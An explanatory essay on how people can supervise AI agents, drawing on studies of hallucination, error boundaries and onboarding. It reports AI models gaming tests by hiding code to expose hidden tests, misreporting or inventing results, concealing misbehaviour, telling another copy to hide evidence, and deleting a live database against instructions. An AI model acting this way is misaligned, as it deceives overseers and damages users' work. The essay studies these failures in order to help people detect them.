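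Colleagues who don't understand their material often show it. They hesitate when asked, leave a query in the margin, or write clumsily about the part they didn't understand, and an experienced manager checks those places again. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026), a review of research on working with AI, argues that a mental model borrowed from human coworkers misleads people because language models give no indication of uncertainty and produce plausible answers whether or not they are true. This overstates the problem for the newest models, some of which decline most of the questions they can't answer, but it is fair for the answers they do give. Human signals are imperfect too, since some people are fluent and wrong, but a supervisor who has used these signals for years will probably keep relying on them with a machine that doesn't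 produce them.

Asking the model again in a fresh session is an easy test. Because the model chooses tokens partly by chance, a guess may come out differently the second time, and if the analyst gets two different tax rates, she knows she needs to find the official one. She learns much less if the answers match, because a model can repeat something it made up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* mentions a case in which ChatGPT, prompted again, returned the same invented titles with new years.

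### Hard tasks done well, easy ones done badly

An AI system that does the difficult part of a job well often gets simple parts wrong. Managers may not expect this, because people who can do a difficult job can usually do the simple parts too, and a manager who sees the difficult part done well can reasonably stop worrying about the rest. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) documented an early form of the problem. Larger and more heavily trained models solved harder problems than earlier models did, but still made mistakes on problems that people considered easy. They also more often gave wrong answers where older models had declined to answer. The best current models are less prone to answering wrongly instead of declining, as Gemini 4 Argon's 4% shows, but their abilities are still uneven.

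Artificial Analysis (November 2025) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models it tested, at 28%. In two other tests, Haiku invented the fewest software packages of five models but the most academic references of ten. The three tests used different questions and compared different models, so they don't show how Haiku ranks overall. But they suggest that a supervisor can't use a single published hallucination rate to predict how a model will do on her own task.

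*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found the same unevenness within a single long assignment. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented computing hardware and web access to produce a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers behind each original paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's version.

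The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers, and people intervened only over logistics, the deadline and the readability of the text. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the first results disappointed, and presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent tried several signals for detecting a change in data, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough to reject them without review.

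An impressive set of experiments was therefore no evidence that the conclusion followed from them, or even that anyone had checked the page count. Unusually, the prose was a partial warning sign in this case, since one reviewer found it dense and so heavily hedged that it obscured what the agent had done. But the researchers had already asked for a more readable version, and a supervisor who does the same may get clearer sentences about the same weak experiments.

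Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and some members of the team were publicly sceptical about AI automating research. The team took precautions against its own bias, including a survey of twelve collaborators before the results were known. The answers show that even people who study AI professionally find it hard to guess where an agent will fail. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agent to take shortcuts. But nine of the eleven who answered the question expected it to get stuck in technical errors, and it resolved all but one of them.

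Supervisors therefore have reason to judge each part of a job separately. The analyst might check the route list and the dates by hand even when the statistical analysis is excellent, because good analysis is only weak evidence that the list and dates are correct.

### Accepting a mistaken premise

The analyst can also introduce an error herself. Fuel costs may seem to have fallen in March only because one haulier's invoices are late. If she asks the agent why costs fell, she has already told it that they did, and a well-argued explanation then makes her mistake look confirmed.

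Kirgis and colleagues say language models are well known for failing to question the premise of a request. They cite SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that models had still not mastered in mid-2026, although they did very well on harder technical tests. They see a related fault in their own agents, which kept refining a study after reviewers objected to its basic design. Training may make the problem worse if the people who rate a model's answers prefer the ones that agree with them.

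Models do reject some false premises. In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about artworks and research papers that were either fictitious or real but obscure. Models were more likely to decline to answer about the fictitious items and more likely to invent answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that models guess about obscure items because their training data contains some traces of them, while it contains nothing that matches a made-up title. If so, the most dangerous premises are nearly right, the kind a competent supervisor is likely to supply. Neither study measures how often models go along with users' mistakes in ordinary work.

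The sign of this problem is an answer that repeats the question's wording and goes straight to an explanation. The analyst can expose it by asking neutrally whether costs changed in March and whether the data are complete. She can also ask in a new session why costs rose. If the agent explains the rise as readily as it explained the fall, it has not checked whether either happened.

### What goes missing

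Most tests of accuracy can't detect when a draft omits something, such as a route, because they score only what the model wrote. *HalluHard*, for example, divides the number of unsupported claims by the number of claims examined, so an answer isn't penalized for leaving out a vital fact. This helps explain why omission has no headline figure comparable to those for invented references.

Kirgis and colleagues recorded how their agents dropped instructions. The agents acknowledged the rules on how long to explore ideas and then ignored them. One planned to compare three methods over at least a day and a half, saw some positive results from the first, and disregarded the other two after five hours. Each agent had a paid credit for the best available review tool, but only one used it. These counts come from two runs and are weak evidence of how often an agent would skip a route in a fuel report.

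The researchers attribute the pattern to what they call instruction drift. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a task exceeds this limit, the surrounding software condenses earlier material to make room, and an instruction from the first hour may no longer be usable. A supervisor is therefore most likely to find something missing in long jobs.

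The analyst can't see from the finished draft that something is missing, so she needs to check it against a list she made before reading it. If she writes down the 14 routes and 12 months first, she can tick them off in a few minutes. Reading the draft carefully would take longer and might not reveal the gap.

### Meeting the test instead of the goal

An agent that has to pass a test may find a way to do so without doing the work. A likely cause is training on automatically scored tasks, which rewards anything that earns the score, including tricks the developers did not foresee. Prompts and the wording of instructions also seem to affect how often agents do this.

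The clearest measurement of cheating comes from METR (2026), which evaluates AI models independently of their developers. In June 2026, it tried to establish the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited faults in the test environment or used a disallowed strategy. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software, but did not publish the rate.

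The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

For the same model on the same set of tasks, the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It also says that OpenAI's staff had to approve the post before publication, but that this review did not change its conclusions.

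The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, behaved differently when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their research tasks with it. It registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. They found no significant cheating in their Opus 4.8 runs either. One good run is weak reassurance, since OpenAI acknowledges cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in documentation quoted by the trade publication R&D World. A supervisor should probably expect such behaviour most where an automatic test decides whether the work is finished.

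Suppose the analyst tells the agent that the route totals in the freight report must add up to the company total. The agent could meet that requirement by adding a line called "other adjustments" equal to whatever is missing. Similarly, an agent may write code that returns the expected answers for the test cases but nothing useful for other inputs. A test that the agent has not seen can catch both problems. The analyst can pick a route at random and rebuild its total from the invoices. The programmer can try new inputs and also check the test files for changes.

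### Reports that misstate what the agent did

After an agent finishes a long task, most supervisors read its summary first, and some read only the summary. Like any other text from the model, the summary can describe a check that the agent never ran.

Such a statement may be a plain mistake. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) describe a recorded programming session in which an agent reported that a login step was missing, although it had already inspected the code containing that step. They labelled false statements like this, as well as impossible actions, in a selection of recorded sessions, and counted 52 such errors in the 78 sessions set aside for testing. The labels are provisional and the sessions are not a random sample, so the count is only a rough indication that such errors are common enough to look for.

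Other cases look more like concealment. METR lists concealing misbehaviour among the tendencies of GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI shared with it. The incidents included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR doesn't say how often they occurred. Kirgis and colleagues found five instances in which a subagent, a helper assigned part of the job by the main agent, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five, but the researchers had specifically told it to double-check its helpers. A supervisor can give the same instruction, but it won't correct errors in the main agent's own summary to her.

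True statements can also mislead. The research agents sent their drafts to several automated reviewers, and nearly all the reviewers were critical. In their final reports, both agents highlighted the most lenient reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

The analyst can check the summary by comparing a few of its claims with the log. If one claim is that the agent reconciled 14 routes with the invoices, the log should show that it opened the invoices for all 14. This takes much less time than reading the whole log, because she knows what to look for.

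### Early mistakes in long tasks

A wrong statement early in a task can become a premise for later steps. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Models hallucinated more as the conversation went on in tasks that required citations, but less in programming, apparently because users' questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

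Controlled experiments suggest that one error can cause later ones. Yan and colleagues cite one in which researchers inserted wrong steps into a model's earlier text and its accuracy on later steps dropped. Larger models showed the same effect, but the tested versions that reasoned at length before answering did not. Yan and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to records of agents at work, and the one that used the history of recent errors predicted new errors better than the one that did not. Recent errors are therefore a useful warning sign, though this comparison does not prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult stretch of work could produce both. Errors also fade sometimes. In another study they cite, false statements became weaker as work passed through a chain of agents, but correct facts were also lost.

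An agent can persist in a mistake even when it has evidence against it. One of Kirgis and colleagues' research agents discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours and settled on a negative result. It never reconsidered, although it had 110 hours left. When its automated reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, it added caveats and narrowed its claims.

Supervisors often start by checking the conclusions, where an early error has had the most effects and is hardest to trace. An analyst would do better to check the first few steps, such as which columns the agent used and what period it selected, before she reads any charts. If she finds an error there, telling the agent may not be enough, because the mistaken text remains in its context. Starting a new session with the correction in the instructions removes that text.

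### Actions beyond the task

Some failures happen outside the document. An agent exceeds its scope when it does something its instructions forbid or its supervisor never authorised. In 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to restrict its changes. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get round restrictions. A careless action can be just as serious. One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents saved an access token, which works like a password, among the project's files.

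A written restriction is text in the model's input. It makes some outputs less likely but can't block them, and in a long task it may drop out of the context. With a permission setting, the computer blocks a forbidden command whatever the model generates. For example, an agent that can only read the fuel database can't delete it. Yan and colleagues therefore call permissions and separate working environments the first line of defence, and leave human supervision to deal with what gets past them.

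Neither METR nor Kirgis and colleagues publish a rate for unauthorised actions, and one company's rate would be a poor guide to another's because it depends on what the agent can access. Even if the report the analyst receives is faultless, she has to check the list of commands, changed files and sent messages to find out whether the agent also emailed a haulier for the missing invoices.

### Why this knowledge expires

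Developers replace and retrain models every few months, and each change can remove a familiar failure or introduce a new one. Kirgis and colleagues saw this when they switched systems on one research task. The agent with Opus 4.8 finished with 59% of its model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, used up the whole budget in just over two days and had almost nothing left for writing the paper. A supervisor who had learned from the first agent to watch for stopping too early would have watched for the wrong problem in the second. Other faults appeared in both, including experiments too small to support a conclusion.

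Rankings change just as fast. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate in November 2025, at 28%, but by April 2026 a version of Grok 4.20 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with 17%. The October edition, with Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, used a revised set of questions, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Published advice also goes out of date. Saßmannshausen and Wagener's review, from February 2026, illustrates AI's weaknesses with a success rate below 2% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, but that figure is for models from 2024. By September 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had declared its hardest tier saturated.

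How often a model fails can depend on its settings. On the legal questions in *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with reasoning switched off and in 25.7% with reasoning set to high, though it hallucinated more often on medium than on low. An employer who switches to a cheaper setting may therefore change how often the tool fails without changing its name, and the supervisor may never hear about the switch.

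Fewer visible faults can also be a bad sign. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because people could detect the misbehaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

To test for changes of this kind, the analyst could keep a dozen past tasks on which the agent made mistakes, with the correct results, and rerun them whenever the model or its settings change. A dozen cases are too few to measure how often a rare error occurs, but they will show whether the failures she knows about are still there. The table gives her a starting list of failures, although only experiments on people can establish whether knowing the list improves her checking.

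| Failure mode | Visible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or unsupported source | Often none; sometimes details that do not match | Open the source and find the claim in it |
| Confident wrong answer | None in the wording | Look up the fact; ask again in a fresh session |
| Uneven ability | Excellent difficult work beside a simple slip | Check each part separately, including the easy ones |
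| Mistaken premise accepted | The answer repeats the question's assumption | Ask neutrally, or assume the opposite |
| Silent omission | None | Compare with a list made before reading |
| Test met, goal missed | Perfect scores; unexplained balancing items | Apply a test the agent has not seen |
| False report of work done | Claims of checks without details | Compare a few claims with the log |
| Early mistake carried forward | The same odd figure or assumption recurs | Verify the first steps; restart with the correction |
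| Action beyond the task | Often none in the report | Review commands, changed files and messages; limit permissions |

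## Experiments on what supervisors should know about the AI

The analyst could learn where her agent tends to go wrong, such as in months with late invoices, or she could learn how a language model produces text, in the hope that this will tell her when to be suspicious. Researchers have tested both kinds of knowledge. In a simple game, people learned where an AI system failed and overrode it at the right moments. In an experiment with a writing tool, people who had learned how it worked missed more errors than people who had learned only how to use it, although that difference is statistically fragile.

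### Learning where a tool fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn a system's error boundary, which they define as a function that indicates whether the AI's recommendation is correct for each input. The user's mental model is a second function, which indicates whether the user trusts the AI on each input. Where the two disagree, the user either accepts a wrong recommendation or rejects a right one.

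A user and an AI system may also have different information. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system's advice to decide whether to put a patient on a costly outpatient programme. The doctor may know that the patient often skips medication, a fact missing from the electronic record. The doctor will then judge when the advice is wrong partly from information the system lacks.

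The researchers built a game about an assembly line to study how people learn a boundary. Participants had to decide whether each passing object was defective. They could accept a recommendation from an AI called Marvin or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned them nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

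With these payments, if Marvin is right with probability p, accepting its recommendation earns 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average. That is positive only if p is above 0.8, so a participant should press the button whenever Marvin's chance of being right is below 80%. The high penalty imitates work in which mistakes do much more harm than correct decisions do good.

The researchers generated the rule for defective objects at random, so participants couldn't learn to judge the objects on their own. To score high, they had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, and they saw the result after every choice. For each version of the game, the researchers hired 25 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't playing seriously, which left about 19 per version.

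Participants learned over the rounds, narrowing the gap between their earnings and those of a perfect player. Marvin was wrong about every small circle, whatever its colour, and one participant's record shows how unevenly she learned this. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. Several losses later she overrode it on the blue ones too, then made a mistake on a red one again. It took her about 45 rounds to treat all small circles alike, and she made few mistakes after that.

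Her first rule was too narrow. Bansal and colleagues call this an over-fitted mental model, and they call one that is too broad over-generalised. For example, a participant might distrust Marvin on all small objects although it fails only on small circles. If the analyst finds a wrong fuel total for one haulier, she could make either mistake. She may start checking that haulier every month when the cause is late invoices from any haulier, or she may distrust all of the agent's totals and redo work that was right.

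### Simple and consistent boundaries

A boundary is easier to learn if it is parsimonious, meaning that a short description covers it. Bansal and colleagues compared a version in which Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, with a version in which it failed on two unrelated kinds, such as red squares and small circles. Participants scored higher when Marvin failed on only one kind. They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because each error then had more possible explanations.

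A longer description isn't always worse, though. With a single kind of failure and a fixed number of features, scores rose as the rule included more conditions. The researchers attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. A participant who has to be wary only of small red circles can accept Marvin's advice on nearly everything else.

Boundaries also differ in stochasticity, or how much chance blurs them. A completely consistent boundary separates all errors from all correct answers, while a more stochastic one only makes errors more or less likely. The experiment tested four versions, and the payments show what a participant who knew the odds would earn on average by accepting Marvin's advice in each.

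| Chance of error on the "bad" objects | Chance of error on the others | Average result of accepting on "bad" objects | Average result of accepting on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

When Marvin erred only on the bad objects, the share of participants who made the best choice rose with practice and approached 100%. Learning was still harder when Marvin's errors were more random. In the 70% version, fewer than half the participants trusted Marvin in some rounds where it was right. When Marvin also erred on 15% of the other objects, participants barely improved, and only about half chose correctly throughout. They also had less reason to try, since even a perfect understanding of the odds earned them only 1 cent per accepted recommendation.

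That last version is probably closest to a language model. Bansal and colleagues explain that a boundary can look random to a user because the system depends on features the user can't see. The analyst sees a route and a month, but the agent's accuracy may depend on the exact wording of her instructions or on how much text came before. The agent also chooses tokens partly by chance. She may therefore learn that errors are more common on some routes but never find a group of outputs she can safely leave unchecked.

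The game also made learning easier than it is in most jobs. The objects had only a few features, and participants found out immediately whether they had been right and could get a perfect answer by pressing a button. The analyst may hear of an error weeks later or never. Discarding the lowest scorers was a reasonable guard against careless players, but it may also have removed some people who tried and failed to learn. The experiments show that people can learn a simple boundary if they get quick feedback, and that two systems with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. They don't show how well anyone learns the boundary of a current AI agent.

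*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published in July in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, points out that researchers have rarely compared different patterns of AI error. The basic question is still fairly open seven years after the Marvin game.

### When an update moves the boundary

When users have learned where an AI fails, replacing it with a more accurate version can make the team of user and AI perform worse. A companion paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), examined whether an update is compatible with its users' experience. An update is fully compatible if the new version still gets right everything the old version got right. If it makes new errors on inputs that users have learned to trust it with, they have no reason to check those inputs.

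The researchers tested machine-learning methods on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that the methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed a training method that penalises new errors and lets a developer trade some accuracy for more compatibility, or the reverse. The analyst can't influence how a developer trains a language model, but she can expect an update to introduce some errors in places she has stopped checking.

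An invented example shows how much a supervisor gains by knowing where her agent tends to make errors, and how much she can lose when that pattern changes. The agent writes 100 short route summaries a month, and ten contain an error. Eight of those ten are among the 20 summaries of cross-border routes, which she can recognise at a glance. She has time to check 20 summaries carefully, and a careful check always finds any error.

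If she picks 20 summaries at random, she will find two errors on average, because one summary in ten is wrong. If she checks the 20 cross-border routes instead, she will find eight. Knowing where errors are more common lets her find four times as many with the same amount of work.

Then the developer updates the agent. It now handles border crossings better but makes new mistakes on domestic routes with several fuel stops.

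| Situation | Errors in total | Errors on cross-border routes | Found by 20 random checks, on average | Found by checking cross-border routes | Missed when checking cross-border routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| After it, with the same accuracy | 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| After it, with higher accuracy | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 3 | 5 |

After the update, checking the cross-border routes is still better than checking at random, but the number of missed errors rises from two to seven. Even if the new version makes fewer errors overall, the number of missed errors rises from two to five, which is the effect Bansal and colleagues warn about.

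The analyst used to find eight errors a month and now finds three, so she will probably conclude that the agent has improved. But she can't tell from her checks on cross-border routes whether the errors have disappeared or moved to other routes. To find out, she has to check some domestic routes as well.

Suppose she moves five of her 20 checks to randomly chosen domestic routes. Before the update, this would have reduced her expected catch from eight errors to about six, but it gives her some chance of noticing a change. Five random checks have a 12% chance of finding at least one error if the 80 domestic routes contain two, and about a 37% chance if they contain seven. Since five checks would probably find none of the seven errors in a single month, it makes sense to check more domestic routes just after an update and return to the targeted checks once she knows the new pattern.

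### Learning how a tool works

The analyst could learn how the agent works instead of learning its failures case by case. Researchers distinguish a functional mental model, which covers what a system does and how to use it, from a structural one, which also covers how it works inside. The structural kind may help. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood the system's logic were better able to override unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate the controls.

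Rismani and colleagues tested whether the same is true of an AI writing assistant. They recruited 48 people who regularly used English at work or in their studies but had little familiarity with such tools, and randomly assigned 24 to each of two groups. The functional group watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The structural group watched a nine-minute video that covered the same material and also explained how the assistant worked: a language model generates a set of suggestions, the software filters them, and the text already on the page affects what the model suggests.

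Each participant then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Pressing the Tab key showed up to five ways to continue the text, written by GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model. Participants could accept one or ignore them all, and could type instructions to steer later suggestions. The researchers had programmed the software to put a grammatical or spelling error into two of every five suggestions. They chose these kinds of errors because they are fairly clear and easy to fix, so a participant who let one through had probably not checked carefully.

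The longer video taught people more. In the structural group, 79% knew that the software filters the model's suggestions, compared with 21% of the functional group. In the structural group, 67% also correctly said that the instructions and the letter went to the same model, compared with 25% of the functional group. The researchers expected the structural group to steer the tool more deliberately, accept fewer flawed suggestions and write better letters.

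The table gives some of the results. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the videos had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Functional group | Structural group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions per 100 words | 7.1 | 7.4 | 0.41 |
| Share of requests that led to an accepted suggestion | 65% | 69% | 0.25 |
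| Share of the letter's characters that the participant typed | 61% | 58% | 0.31 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that contained an error | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.08 |
| Accepted suggestions with an error per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.015 |

The groups used the tool in much the same way, with no significant difference in how much they edited accepted suggestions or how many instructions they gave. But the structural group accepted nearly twice as many flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Grammarly, a commercial language checker, also recommended more corrections per word in their finished letters. Researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone and found no significant difference between the groups.

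Both groups exercised some judgement. Two in five suggestions were flawed, so choosing blindly would have led to errors in about 40% of accepted suggestions, compared with 22.6% in the structural group. In interviews, all participants said they had noticed errors in the suggestions. Some avoided those suggestions, while others accepted them and fixed the mistakes afterwards. Nobody described knowingly leaving an error in.

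Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as one explanation. Someone who has just seen a clear account of how a tool works may feel that the tool is competent, or that they have mastered it, and read its suggestions less carefully. The structural group rated the assistant easier to use (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.9), but the difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for testing five such ratings. They also suggest that the structural group may have paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to its grammar. Or participants may have preferred to finish quickly, which would be reasonable for a practice letter.

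There are good reasons to doubt that the longer video made people worse at catching errors. An earlier pilot with eight people had the opposite result, with flaws in 22% of the suggestions accepted by the functional group and 11% of those accepted by the structural group. The researchers used this large difference to decide how many people to recruit for the main experiment. Eight people are too few to outweigh the 48 in that experiment, but the reversal suggests that differences between participants may be about as large as any effect of the video.

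The functional group also had more native English speakers, 16 of its 24 members compared with ten in the structural group. When the researchers included native language in the analysis, the p-value for accepted errors per word rose from 0.015 to 0.07, so the difference between the groups was no longer significant. That analysis covered only errors accepted from the tool. The Grammarly count also includes mistakes in the text that participants wrote themselves, which was more than half of each letter, so a difference in language skills could easily affect it.

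The experiment has a more basic limitation as a test of structural knowledge. The planted errors came from an additional step, separate from the process the video explained, in which the software prompted the model to rewrite two randomly chosen suggestions and put a mistake in each. Knowing that a language model produces likely continuations of a text could not help anyone predict which suggestions these would be. Adaptive cruise control, by contrast, often fails for reasons that follow from its logic. For example, its sensor may be unable to detect a stationary car, and a driver who knows this knows when to brake.

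The result is therefore only weak evidence that explanations of AI make people careless, but it gives better reason not to assume that they make people more careful. The structural group learned correct facts about the tool and showed no sign of catching more errors. Employers can't count an hour spent teaching staff how language models work as training in checking unless it also covers which failures to expect and where.

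Longer use might also have changed the result. *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) criticises earlier research for treating people as static recipients of AI recommendations, even though working with a system can change how they think about it. A participant who watches a video and writes for 20 minutes has little time to revise a first impression. The analyst has used her agent for months, and her understanding of it probably comes more from the errors she has found than from anything she learned at the start.

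### What people conclude from the errors they see

An AI system's errors can mislead its supervisor. The system can fail at an easy task and succeed at a hard one, so a mistake in simple addition is weaker evidence about the rest of its work than the same mistake by a person would be.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people react to errors of this kind. In the experiment, designed at Microsoft Research, 577 adults in the United States watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. Easy diagrams had three boxes in a row, and harder ones had more boxes and a fork. The researchers decided in advance whether each participant would see one, three or five failures, and whether these would be on the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

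Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. Each success earned them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and participants who bid at least that much paid the random price, not their bid. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so a bid measures how much they are willing to rely on the tool.

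Participants who had seen more errors bid less, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected a tool to keep succeeding at the same rate and cared only about average winnings would have bid up to 45 cents for one that had succeeded nine times in ten, and up to 25 cents for one that had succeeded five times in ten. Actual bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. However, participants had reason to consider more than the tool's record, since they might write poor instructions or dislike taking risks.

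Participants who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen failures on hard ones bid 25, a difference that was not significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more, citing two earlier studies in which people thought a system less accurate after it erred on an easy task than after it erred on a hard one. Their own participants also lowered their general expectations of AI more after easy failures, but this hardly affected their bids. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after seeing five errors on easy diagrams than after seeing five on hard ones, as the researchers had predicted.

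The bids measure how willing people are to use a tool, not how well they check its work. A participant who bids 21 cents for every diagram has become more cautious in general. One who bids 40 cents for complex diagrams and almost nothing for simple ones has learned where the tool fails, and could use that to decide what to check. Because the published comparison averages the bids, it can't show how many participants learned this.

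Anthis and colleagues explain their result using two properties of a tool's abilities, alignment and clarity. A tool's abilities are aligned when it succeeds and fails where the user expects, and clear when the user is confident about where it succeeds and fails. Unlike a person, a calculator is superb at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, yet people rely on it without hesitation because it behaves as they expect. A tool that defies expectations can still become clear to users if they have enough experience with it or if its pattern of errors is easy to notice. If this is right, a supervisor can work well with a tool that has strange weaknesses, as long as those weaknesses are easy to recognise. The researchers propose to test this by making some error patterns hard to spot and telling some participants what the pattern is.

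A supervisor of a general-purpose agent has a harder problem, because she gives it many kinds of task and sees how it does on only some of them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan examine the human generalization function, their term for how people use an AI system's performance on one task to predict whether it will succeed on another. Anthis and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people often can't effectively use an example of an AI system's performance to predict how it will do on a different task.

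Watching the agent do more impressive statistical work teaches the analyst almost nothing about its route lists. She would learn more by spending a few minutes checking an old list against the database. Experience with one task therefore helps her supervise that task, but it may make her too confident about the agent's work on a different one.

### Telling people where the boundary lies

In the Marvin game, participants had to lose money to discover where the AI failed. A supervisor could avoid some of these losses if someone told her where the AI fails. Bansal and colleagues considered this approach promising and mentioned work by Besmira Nushi, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz, who used decision trees to predict and display the conditions under which a model fails. A decision tree is a chain of simple questions, such as whether a patient is over 60 and then whether their blood pressure is high.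 Developers used the results to find faults in the model, but a user could use the same tree to decide what to check.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, applies this idea to onboarding, the introduction people receive before they start to use a system. It combines onboarding with rules in ordinary language, which software learns from data. For the freight agent, a rule might read, "Check the exchange date on routes that cross a border." *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, by Cabrera and colleagues, takes a similar approach, giving users a description of how the system behaves.

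Learning such a rule from experience takes a long time. In the invented example, the agent was wrong on eight of 20 cross-border routes and two of 80 domestic ones. An analyst who checks 20 summaries at random each month will see about four cross-border routes, one or two of them wrong, and could easily attribute the errors to chance. If ten analysts combine their results, they will have about 40 cross-border cases after one month, with 16 errors, and the pattern will be hard to miss. So as long as people record the errors they find, an employer can provide this knowledge more easily than individual supervisors can acquire it.

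A fair trial of such teaching has to count both the errors people catch and the good work they reject, since people who have just heard about a tool's failures may reject more of everything. The payments in the Marvin game guarded against this, because a participant who overrode a correct recommendation gave up 4 cents. A trial with written reports would also need to measure the time participants spend redoing sound work.

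Such teaching can still help when a tool marks the outputs it is unsure of. Bansal and colleagues note that people have difficulty interpreting statements about probability. Even someone who understands the number may not know what to do about it. *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, a 2025 paper by Ulrike Schäfer, Lars Sipos and Claudia Müller-Birn, proposes guidance about the system's capabilities to address the shortcomings of uncertainty displays. If the freight agent marks a figure as 60% certain, the analyst knows only that it is doubtful. If she also knows that the agent often picks the wrong exchange date, she can look up the date. She still needs to check some of the figures marked as certain, since the agent can mark a wrong figure that way.

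### Four kinds of knowledge

Knowing where a tool fails helps the analyst only if she can recognise an error. Players of the Marvin game did not need this skill because they had the button. In an office, the analyst needs to know how to verify a claim and which claims she cannot verify. The experiments have tested some of the four kinds of knowledge in the table much more than others.

| Kind of knowledge | Example for the analyst | What it lets her do | Main weakness |
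|---|---|---|---|
| How the tool works | It writes its summary in the same way as any other text | Anticipate failures she has not yet seen | Often too general to identify a particular error |
| Where it fails | It often gets cross-border routes wrong | Spend her time where errors are common | An update can make it wrong |
| How to verify | She can rebuild a route's total from the invoices | Settle whether a doubtful figure is right | Takes time, and does not tell her which figures to doubt |
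| Limits of her own competence | She can't read the Polish contracts | Pass the work to someone who can check it | Does not find the error by itself |

Among these experiments, the clearest support is for knowing where a tool fails, because participants in the Marvin game earned more as they learned this. The freight example suggests that this knowledge can matter more than skill at verifying. With 20 targeted checks, the analyst would look at eight errors. If she recognised only half of them, she would still catch four, twice as many as a perfect checker who chose 20 summaries at random. The size of this advantage depends on how concentrated the errors are. If they were evenly spread, she would gain nothing from targeting, and the number she caught would depend on how well she checked.

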